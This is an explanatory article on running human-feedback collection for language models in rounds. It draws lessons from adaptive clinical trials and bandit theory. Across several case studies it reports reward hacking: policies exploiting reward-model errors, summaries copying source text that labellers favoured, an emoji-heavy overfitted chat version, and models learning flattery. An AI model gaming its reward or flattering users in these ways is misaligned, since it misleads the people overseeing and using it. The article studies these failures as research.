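# Staging rounds of human feedback collection: lessons from adaptive clinical trials

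## Background: preference data and adaptive trials

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a scoring model to their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. Developers often repeat this process in rounds. In each round they collect preferences, retrain on them and choose what to ask next, so the preferences from one round affect both the model and the questions in the next.

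Adaptive clinical trials have a similar loop, in which investigators look at the results so far and may change the plan for later patients. Statisticians have studied how such changes affect a trial's conclusions since the 1970s, and much of their work applies to feedback rounds. Some of it does not, mainly because it assumes a treatment that stays the same throughout the trial, whereas a language model changes as it is trained.

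### From a comparison to a trained policy

An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. One person asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person preferred that answer. The record used for training contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

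Annotators often answer on a scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no tie option. Anthropic, like other developers, still reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training on them. A win is also only relative. If both responses are wrong, the label marks the less bad one. Sometimes the two responses are nearly identical, as in a pair ChatGPT once showed Lambert, and the choice between them is noisy.

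The next step turns wins into scores. A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons to score responses: it gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one item to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

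Suppose annotators compare response A with response B 100 times and choose A 75 times. The score difference that makes this result most likely is ln(75/25), about 1.10. If response C beats B in 60 comparisons out of 100, C's score is ln(60/40), about 0.41, above B's. A is then 0.69 ahead of C, and the formula predicts, without any direct comparisons between them, that A will beat C two thirds of the time. This saves a lot of labelling if preferences follow the formula. If annotators prefer C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three results. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the fitted model cannot represent the true pattern of preferences.

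A real dataset rarely has 100 labels on one pair, so the reward model has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others. Developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the response's score. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If two responses score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose it and 1.31 if not. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

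This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Because the scores have no fixed zero, a rise in average reward from 2.1 under one round's reward model to 2.6 under the next round's is not, on its own, evidence of improvement.

The language model in training is called the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Developers want it to earn more reward without wandering too far from the model it started as. They therefore maximise

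$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If A and B from above are the only responses available and are equally likely at the start, this policy gives A 75% of the time with $\tau=1$, 90% of the time with $\tau=0.5$, and almost always with $\tau=0.1$.

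Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, approaches this optimum by sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model and updating the policy in small steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but still assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

The reward model only approximates what people want. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the labelled data, and Liu and colleagues point out that good accuracy on the old comparisons does not guarantee good accuracy on these responses. The policy may learn to produce wordy or repetitive responses that score well but that people dislike. This is one reason to run another round with on-policy data, which consists of comparisons between responses generated by the current policy or a closely related one.

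### What makes a trial adaptive

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to two or more arms. Each arm gets a different treatment, and one is often a placebo or the standard care. Random assignment means that sicker patients end up concentrated in one arm only by luck, so a large difference in outcomes is evidence that the treatment caused it. In the traditional sequence described in *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018), investigators design the trial, run it as designed, and analyse the data once they have all of it.

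Statisticians judge such a design by how it would perform over many hypothetical repetitions. The false positive rate is the chance that the trial finds an effect when the treatment has none; drug trials typically hold it to 2.5% in a one-sided test. Power is the chance that the trial detects a real effect. Bias is the difference between the average estimate across repetitions and the true value.

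An adaptive trial includes at least one interim analysis, a planned look at the data before collection is complete. Depending on what they find, the investigators may stop the trial early, enrol more patients, drop an arm or change the probability that a patient is assigned to each arm. TAILoR, a trial of the drug telmisartan in people with HIV, began with three doses and a control arm. Once they had results for half of the planned maximum of 336 patients, the investigators dropped the two lower doses and continued with the highest dose and the control.

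They could do this without spoiling the trial because the rules for such changes already existed. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), guidance from the US drug regulator, reserves the term "adaptive design" for trials whose possible modifications were planned before anyone compared the arms on the accumulating data. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the body that harmonises drug regulation between countries, recommends specifying them in the protocol before the trial starts. It excludes unplanned changes, even those that an independent monitoring committee proposes after unexpected results. This is partly because a false positive rate depends on all the ways a trial could have gone, so nobody can calculate it without knowing what the investigators would have done with different data. A feedback team that reads the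 labels from round two and only then decides how to run round three is adapting, but regulators would not call its procedure an adaptive design.

An allocation rule decides which arm receives the next patient. If the rule depends on outcomes already seen, the sampling is adaptive, and trial statisticians call it response-adaptive randomisation. Pallmann and colleagues describe a small leukaemia trial that used this method to compare a standard drug combination with two experimental ones. All three arms began with an equal chance of receiving the next patient. The standard arm's chance stayed at one third while all three were open, and the other two arms' chances changed with their patients' results. After 24 patients, one experimental arm's chance had fallen to about 7%, and the investigators closed that arm. They ended the trial after 34 patients, when the other experimental arm's chance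 had fallen to 4%. The standard treatment had succeeded in 10 of 18 patients, and the experimental ones in 3 of 11 and 0 of 5.

The propensity is the probability with which the allocation rule chose an arm, at the time of the choice. The first patient in the leukaemia trial had a propensity of one third for each arm. The values differed for later patients, but the investigators always knew them because the rule produced them. The trial also illustrates a risk of fast adaptation. A treatment that works in 30% of patients still has about a 17% chance of failing in five patients out of five, and once its arm has closed, no later patients can provide evidence that it works.

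### How far the comparison holds

The parts of a feedback round line up with the parts of a trial fairly well:

| Trial | Feedback round | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt, with the annotator who judges it | A patient usually gets one treatment; two models can answer the same prompt |
| Treatment | Candidate response, or the model that writes it | A drug stays fixed; a policy changes with each retraining |
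| Outcome | Preference label | An outcome describes one patient on one treatment; a label only ranks two responses |
| Interim analysis | Review of the labels and retraining | An interim analysis changes who gets which treatment; retraining changes the treatment |

An arm in feedback collection can be a pair of models or a category of prompts, whatever the allocation rule divides labels among.

Feedback collection is in some respects easier to adapt than a clinical trial. A label takes minutes, while the outcome in the leukaemia trial took up to 50 days. FDA notes that response-adaptive randomisation works best when outcomes come quickly, and ICH warns that adaptation may not be worthwhile if patients enrol much faster than their results arrive. A developer can also give the same prompt to both models and to several annotators, which removes much of the chance variation that randomisation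 has to average out in a trial.

The most serious difference from a clinical trial is that the policy changes between rounds. Liu and colleagues observe that standard ranking methods compare a fixed collection of items with fixed scores, whereas RLHF compares newly generated responses. Suppose a developer pools four rounds of comparisons between "our model" and a competitor and finds a win rate of 55%. That figure is an average over four different policies and may not describe any of them, least of all the one the developer is about to release. Some trials also allow treatments to change. PREVAIL II, an Ebola trial, let investigators add new treatments and even replace the standard care in the control arm. But each treatment was clearly identified, and patients who got the old one were counted as having got the old one. Trial methods fit much better when a developer only compares two frozen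 models.

Trials and feedback collection also differ in purpose. Investigators run a confirmatory trial to get an estimate that a regulator can rely on. Developers collect feedback mainly to improve a model, and they may accept a distorted estimate of its quality if the model gets better.

Some trialists favour response-adaptive randomisation on ethical grounds, because it assigns more patients to the treatment that seems to be working better. This is controversial even in medicine. FDA reports that some researchers object to changing the allocation odds based on inconclusive results, and that some doubt the gain in efficiency when there are only two arms. The ethical argument is much weaker for paid annotators, since a person who reads a weak response usually loses only a little time. Some responses are disturbing to read, however, and when a product collects preferences from its own users,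 a bad answer to a medical question may do real harm. A team that gives the leading arm more labels therefore needs another reason, most obviously better training data.

### Training and measurement

A preference label can be used to train a model or to help measure how good one is. The screen may look the same in both cases, and Lambert remarks that whether the preferences of a product's users feed future models or only an evaluation depends on the application. But the two uses require different data. For training, a developer wants comparisons that improve the reward model, so it makes sense to skip easy pairs and concentrate on prompts where the policy is weak. For measurement, the developer wants prompts that represent a definite population and models that do not change. A set of labels with many hard prompts may be excellent for training but give a badly wrong win rate.

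Clinical trials have a similar problem. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline, describes trials that combine learning objectives, such as selecting promising treatments, with confirmatory ones under a single protocol. ICH accepts such combinations within limits. For instance, it allows investigators to choose between two doses midway through a confirmatory trial, but says this should generally not replace a proper dose-finding trial beforehand.

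Measurement begins with an estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. *Are estimands being correctly used?*, a review of UK research protocols, lists what a trial's estimand has to specify: the treatments, the population, the outcome measure, the summary statistic, and the handling of events such as a patient's death or decision to stop treatment. A team collecting human feedback can specify the same things. Its treatments might be two frozen checkpoints, its population last month's user prompts as judged by a given pool of annotators, its outcome the preferred response, and its summary statistic the share of comparisons won. Comparable events might be an annotator skipping a prompt or a model refusing to answer.

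For the win rate of one policy over another, Liu and colleagues give the formula

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\,P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

and the choice of $\rho$, the distribution of prompts, can decide the answer. Say a new model wins 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and 45% on requests for personal advice. If a fifth of users' prompts concern coding, its win rate over those prompts is 50%, no better than the old model. Over an even mix of the two categories it is 57.5%. Both figures are correct, for different estimands. The choice of people matters in the same way, and the survey leaves open whether the target should be an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, or something personal to each user.

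Suppose the team wants to know the win rate on its users' mix of prompts, but sends half of its labels to coding because it wants to improve there. The raw win rate will be about 57.5%. If a random rule chose the prompts and the team recorded the propensity of each choice, the team can later weight the labels to correct the imbalance and recover a win rate of about 50%. If a researcher picked the coding prompts by eye, perhaps choosing those where the model looked weak, the team can't weight the labels this way because it doesn't know what chance each prompt had of being chosen.

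## Why feedback is collected in rounds, and how many are needed

Developers go back to annotators for another round mainly because training a policy leads to responses that no model had written before, so no annotator has judged them. Weighting can correct a skewed mix of prompts, but it can't make up for these missing judgments.

The policy soon writes responses at the upper end of the labelled data, where there are few examples, or beyond it. In those regions, accidental patterns in the labels can determine the score.

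In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for the point at which a policy begins to exploit errors in its reward model. They split a set of comparisons collected at Anthropic into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. Then they trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its responses with both. The two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. A real improvement should raise both scores, so the gap suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first reward model. The test probably misses some of this exploitation, because both reward models learned from the same annotators and the same kinds of response, so they are likely to share some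 errors.

A developer could stop training at that point, or use a heavier penalty to keep the policy near its starting model. Either would limit how much the policy can improve. A new round of on-policy comparisons gives the reward model data on the responses the policy now produces, so training can safely go further.

### From continuous collection to batches

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected labels continuously while the policy trained. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four responses. A schedule fixed how many labels the team needed before training episode $n$ could begin, where an episode is one prompt and one response:

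$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_r^0$ is the number of labels collected before training, $N_r$ is the total number of labels, and $N_\pi$ is the number of episodes (2 million). Training paused if labels fell behind the schedule. The squared term puts most of the labelling early. For example, with 10,000 initial labels and 60,000 in total, the schedule would require 47,500 by the halfway point.

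The team trained the reward model at the start and then retrained it 19 times, each after the same number of new labels. Labels came in faster early on, so about half of the retrainings happened in the first 30% of the policy's training. Each retraining started from the original language model and used all the labels collected so far.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies only on labels of the original model's responses. This worked just as well on the style tasks. On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, people preferred the continuously updated policy's version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). These figures are uncertain because luck in individual training runs may matter a great deal. In the same evaluation, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts.

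Even so, the team decided against continuous collection for future work. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training could break the whole system, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, some of that person's labels might already have shaped the reward model. They also missed a serious flaw in the labels. The final policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

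They recommended working in batches instead: collect labels on a frozen policy, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, and repeat. This makes the labels somewhat less fresh but leaves time to check them. It also gives the team set points to review the data and make decisions, much like the interim analyses of a trial.

Bai and colleagues collected feedback in roughly weekly rounds for about five weeks. They already had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from their initial model, and 52,000 more from a system that usually generated 16 responses and used an early reward model to select among them. They collected another 22,000 from the weekly policies. At each update they trained new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons together. Since training a policy this way narrows the range of its responses, they gave annotators several versions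 at once to keep the data varied.

The final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% of those from the selection system and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, so a reward model's accuracy can fall from round to round even when it has fresh data.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the newer comparisons were better or merely more numerous by training one policy on the 44,000 initial comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy, although both used the same settings and amount of data. This is better evidence for collecting in rounds than Ziegler's summaries provide. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the selection system. The annotator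 pool also changed during the project, and the team thought the pool's quality had probably improved.

Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. By Lambert's count, the company collected preference data for it in 14 stages.

### Fifteen versions of a chat product

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer series, with 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

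A cycle starts with users' conversations with the current version. There are far too many to label, so the team takes a sample. It filters the conversations for privacy and safety, then groups them by similarity of meaning and removes near-duplicates. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, and no character may supply more than 3%. The team also adjusts the mix of languages, regions, purposes, conversation lengths and difficulty levels, either to match real traffic or to reach a target.

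The quotas make sense for training, since a model that learned mostly from its most popular character might play the others badly. But because of them, a win rate on the sample would not describe the average conversation. The team could correct for the cap on characters by weighting if it had recorded their original shares. Correcting for the removal of near-duplicates would be harder, because the number of common requests removed depends on what else is in the sample.

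Annotators then compare pairs of responses and choose the more engaging one. Some read finished conversations, which produces "static" data. Others chat with the character and judge its responses turn by turn, which produces "interactive" data. The team trains Bradley–Terry reward models on these choices and uses them to train the next version.

Before a version replaces the current one, it goes through a seven-day randomised test on real users. Typically 10% of traffic goes to the new model and 10% to the current one. This step most resembles a clinical trial, with two frozen models, random assignment and defined outcomes. The outcomes are breadth, the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged with the product, and depth, the amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch improved on their baselines, by up to 8.8%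 in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The depth figures are less reliable because a new model can change which users engage at all, so the depth comparison may be between different kinds of people despite the random assignment.

Not all of the gains came from feedback. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only baseline. Version 10, which began adding images without a request and also made other changes, gained another 2.1%.

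The best evidence on how quickly preference data ages comes from four reward models that the team trained in late 2024. Each learned from all the data up to a given date, and the team then tested it on every batch, including later ones. These are the accuracies on static comparisons, where guessing would score 50%:

| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
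|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model scored 72.5% on its own batch but 57.2% on one dated less than four weeks later. On interactive data, it scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three, no better than chance.

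Nearly all of the accuracy loss on static data came with the first new batch, and the September model did as well in December as in October. If the gradual movement of the policy were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch had fairly distinct preference patterns, which could come from its prompts, its annotators or the models that wrote its responses. Changed instructions are an unlikely explanation, because the team had kept the annotators' guidelines almost constant.

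In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user conversations. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair scored 60.2% against single labels, barely above the 59.0% of a baseline without that training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model scored 71.0% and the baseline 66.8%. Single labels were therefore good enough to train on but too noisy to show that the training had worked. Testing only on unanimous pairs, however, leaves out the questions on which people differ.

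#### The failure of version 12

The team also tracks how often its reward models score a new version's response above the old version's. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65% on user traffic. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic, but its win rate on conversations from internal testers fell to 43.7%. In the randomised test, however, breadth was almost unchanged (up 0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12's responses also contained an unusual number of emojis.

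Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which the policy moved to responses on which the reward model was unreliable. They now keep the reward-model win rate below 65%, aim for about 60%, and treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Engagement rose again with versions 13 to 15. Still, eight launches and one clear failure are thin support for a threshold, and another team's reward model could become unreliable at 58% or stay sound at 75%. The 65% limit makes more sense as a trigger for extra human testing than as a strict ceiling, which could block a version that really is much better.

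The reward models overestimated even the successful versions. Before the launch, people preferred each new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward models had predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. The small gains still added up, and the win rate against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

#### Fresh prompts

Prompts become outdated, just as labels do. The team trained one checkpoint twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest model and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a randomised test, the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the older ones. In a chat product, the prompt includes the conversation so far, half of which the model wrote, so a new policy creates new prompts as well as new responses.

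The same mechanism can carry unwanted behavior from one round to the next. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was imitating the earlier turns of the conversation, which a team would miss if it looked only at its labels.

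All these gains are in engagement, which seven days of random assignment can measure very well but which need not match users' interests. A character that flatters people, or makes it awkward to leave, could keep them talking without doing them any good. The team found a version of this problem in its own data. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and models trained to predict the thumbs-up learned that association. The team therefore did not train the policy directly on such signals. Results on other qualities were mixed. The share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, but version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, against 68.0% for the Llama model it came from.

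### What to keep from earlier rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated rounds of feedback collection with a large "gold" reward model in place of the annotators. Unlike a product team, the researchers could rerun the same process with different choices. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a new reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained against the new model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. Because the gold model could score any response at any time, the researchers could see exactly when a rising score from the learned reward model no longer meant better responses. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds.

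In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large divergences. The reward models came closer to the gold model with each round, but never close enough to eliminate the problem.

Wolf and colleagues then varied what each round kept from earlier ones. For the reward model's data, they compared three options: only the latest round's labels, a constant-size sample from all rounds, and all the labels pooled. Pooling worked best by a clear margin. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having more labels and little from the variety of the old ones. This is still a good reason to keep old labels, since labels cost much more than retraining a reward model.

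Meta's results also suggest that pooling data from all rounds helps. The December reward model, trained on all the data, scored 74.2% on the September batch, slightly above the 72.5% scored by the model trained only on data up to September. But if annotators or their instructions change over time, old labels may contradict new ones. The simulation could not reveal this risk because its gold model's standards never changed.

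Combining old reward models was less effective than pooling old data. Averaging the models' scores or weights gave about the same results as using the latest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores came close to pooling data by the fourth round, so the advantage of pooling may not hold at larger scales.

Restarting each round's policy from the same initial model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overfitted in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the initial model and the previous policy gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting discards the earlier optimisation, along with any overfitting it caused, but the pooled labels keep the information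 from earlier rounds. Bai and colleagues restarted their policies in this way.

Most methods in the simulation improved little after the third round. This is weak evidence for a general limit of three rounds, because the simulation ran only four, used models that are tiny by current standards, and kept the judge and the source of prompts fixed. At Meta, the largest gain in breadth came with version 14. New features and changing conversations gave Meta's models something to learn in later rounds that the simulation lacked.

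### How many rounds are enough

In a simpler setting, mathematicians have worked out how much a small number of rounds costs. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which each of several arms pays a random reward with an unknown but fixed average. An allocation rule chooses an arm $T$ times and tries to keep its regret small:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^{\star}-\mu_{a_t}\big)$$

Here $\mu^{\star}$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the arm chosen at step $t$. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. A fully adaptive rule can change its choice after every result, but in a batched bandit, results arrive only at the end of each batch.

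Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied the case of two arms with clinical trials in mind. Their rule divides the first batch equally between the arms. If a statistical test then shows that one arm is better, that arm gets everything from then on. If not, the next batch is also split equally, and the last batch goes to whichever arm is ahead. With $M$ batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as $T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$. For 10,000 labels, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives:

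| Batches | Growth of worst-case regret | Value for $T$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T$ | 10,000 |
| 2 | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 |
| 3 | $T^{4/7}$ | 193 |
| 4 | $T^{8/15}$ | 136 |
| 5 | $T^{16/31}$ | 116 |
| No limit | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 |

Adding a second batch helps a great deal, but adding a fifth helps very little. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of arms, using a rule that drops clearly inferior arms after each batch. In a simulation with 50,000 choices among three arms, four batches performed almost as well as a standard algorithm that updates after every result.

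Batch size matters, and equal batches do badly. In the scheme that Gao and colleagues use, the first look at the data comes after $a$ labels. Each later look comes when the total reaches $a$ times the square root of the number of labels at the previous look, with $a$ set so that the last batch ends at $T$, the total number of labels. For three batches and 10,000 labels, $a$ is about 193, so the first two looks come after about 190 and 2,700 labels, and the last batch contains the remaining 7,300.

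The first batch is small because a large difference between arms takes few labels to detect, and each label given to the worse arm is a large loss. When the difference is small, detecting it takes many labels, but little is lost in the meantime. With three equal batches, the team would first check the results after 3,333 labels, and about 1,670 of those would have gone to the worse arm even if 100 labels had been enough to identify it. Gao and colleagues also proved that adjusting the batch sizes in response to the results gains almost nothing, so a team can fix them in advance.

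Whether a few batches are enough depends on the standard. The table describes the worst case over all possible differences between arms. A stricter standard requires a batched rule to match the best fully adaptive rule's rate for each particular difference. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives an algorithm for this standard whose regret bound exceeds the fully adaptive one by a factor of about $T^{1/B}$, where $T$ is the number of labels and $B$ the number of batches. For 10,000 labels, the factor is about 22 with three batches and 2.8 with nine. These are upper bounds, and actual losses may be much smaller, but they suggest using closer to ten batches than three.

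All of this assumes that the arms stay the same. Perchet and colleagues treat each arm's rewards as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so a label from the first batch is as informative as a label from the last. More batches help only by letting the rule redirect its choices sooner. In RLHF a new round also brings a new policy, and the old labels may provide little information about its responses. Meta's team could not have learned everything it needed to know about the October batch from September labels, however many it collected. The bandit results therefore set no upper limit on how many rounds are useful when the policy keeps changing.

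Regret is also the wrong objective for most feedback work, because it penalises every use of the weaker arm, even though a comparison that the weaker response loses can still help train the reward model. And a rule that gives the whole last batch to the leading arm leaves few labels for measuring the others. The theory fits best when a team has several frozen models and wants to find the best one while exposing few users to the rest.

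Contracts often set the number of rounds. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers data every week for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the team should expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. The team hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead, so a team that falls behind can't simply postpone a delivery. It may have to pay for comparisons of responses from a model it has lost confidence in.

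Six deliveries allow at most five revisions, and fewer if retraining and checking take more than a few days. A team could instead group the deliveries into three rounds, with week one as a small first round to test the instructions and the pipeline, weeks two and three as the second, and weeks four to six as the third. The rounds would grow in size, in line with the bandit results, and each retraining would use more data than the last. The team would freeze the policy within each round, which would also make it clear later which model wrote which response.

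A small sample can help a team decide whether to pay for another round. The team can have annotators label 300 random comparisons between responses from the newest policy, then check how many the current reward model predicts correctly. With 300 labels, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a fall in accuracy from 72% to 57%, like the one at Meta, would be unmistakable. A fall of a few points is harder to interpret, because the newest responses may be harder to tell apart, as they were for Bai and colleagues.

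## Choosing which comparisons to collect next

A team that has decided to run another round still has to choose which pairs of responses to show its annotators. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each, it has 280,000 possible pairs, and its budget may cover only 5,000.

Uniform sampling is the simplest allocation rule and the baseline that more complex rules have to beat. It gives every candidate pair the same chance of being chosen, here 1 in 56. The choice doesn't depend on earlier labels, so the sample represents the pool it came from.

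Many teams that think they sample uniformly are already sampling adaptively, because they draw responses from the latest policy. In the earlier example, annotators chose response A over response B in 75 of 100 comparisons. If the starting model writes each response half the time, half of all sampled pairs compare A with B. After training with $\tau=0.5$, the policy writes A 90% of the time, and only 18% of pairs compare the two. With $\tau=0.1$, only about one pair in 30,000 does, and nearly all the others compare A with itself.

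The annotators' choices in one round have changed what they see in the next, so this is adaptive sampling. Developers seldom call it that, perhaps because nobody wrote down the sampling rule. They can still calculate each pair's propensity (its probability of being sampled) from the policy's probabilities for the two responses.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, trace it to a 1933 proposal for assigning patients, which seems to have been the first adaptive design of any kind.

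Suppose a team compares two new checkpoints, each against the same frozen baseline. It starts by treating every win rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for both. It updates each distribution as labels come in, so a checkpoint with $s$ wins and $f$ losses has a Beta($s+1$, $f+1$) distribution. To choose which checkpoint gets the next label, the team draws one random win rate from each distribution and tests the checkpoint with the higher draw. If one checkpoint has won 12 of 20 comparisons and the other 9 of 20, the leader has an 82% chance of getting the next label.

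That is a strong tilt for a lead of three wins. In 2007 the biostatisticians Thall and Wathen suggested a softer version. If $P$ is the probability that an arm is the better of two, its chance of getting the next patient is

$$\frac{P^c}{P^c+(1-P)^c}$$

Setting $c=1$ gives ordinary Thompson sampling, while $c=0$ makes both checkpoints equally likely to get the next label. With $c=1/2$, the leading checkpoint in the example would get the next label 68% of the time.

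The same idea can be used to choose pairs of responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested double Thompson sampling, which draws two sets of plausible scores for the responses to a prompt and selects the top response from each draw. The two responses therefore tend to be good and close in quality. This suits a search for the best response, but their results show that it may not suit training.

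### Uncertainty sampling and the value of a near-tie

Uncertainty sampling chooses the comparisons whose outcomes are hardest to predict. The team fits a reward model to the labels so far, predicts the probability $p$ that annotators will prefer the first response in each candidate pair, and favours pairs with $p$ near one half. It then collects those labels, refits the model and repeats.

The justification comes from Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about the difference between two scores. A 50:50 pair provides 0.25 and a 95:5 pair provides 0.0475, about a fifth as much. The standard error of the estimated difference is roughly one over the square root of the total information. After 100 labels, it is 0.20 for the 50:50 pair and 0.46 for the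 95:5 pair. The 95:5 pair would need about 526 labels to reach 0.20.

This happens because a change in the score difference affects choices most when the scores are close. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 moves the expected split from 50:50 to 73:27, which 100 labels will usually reveal. Raising it from 2.9 to 3.9 only moves the split from about 95:5 to 98:2.

However, a reward model has to learn more than the difference between two particular responses. It has to learn which features of a response people like. Liu and colleagues give the information in a comparison for a reward model that adds up weighted features:

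$$I = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Two nearly identical responses have $p$ close to one half, but $\Delta\phi$ is close to zero, so labeling them provides almost no information.

Suppose the score depends on a single feature with a weight of 2.94. A pair that differs by 0.1 on this feature splits annotators 57:43 and carries 0.0024 units of information about the weight. A pair that differs by 1 splits them 95:5 and carries 0.0475, about 19 times as much. A rule based only on $p(1-p)$ would wrongly rank the first pair higher. If the team can choose any difference, the most informative pair is one that splits annotators about 92:8.

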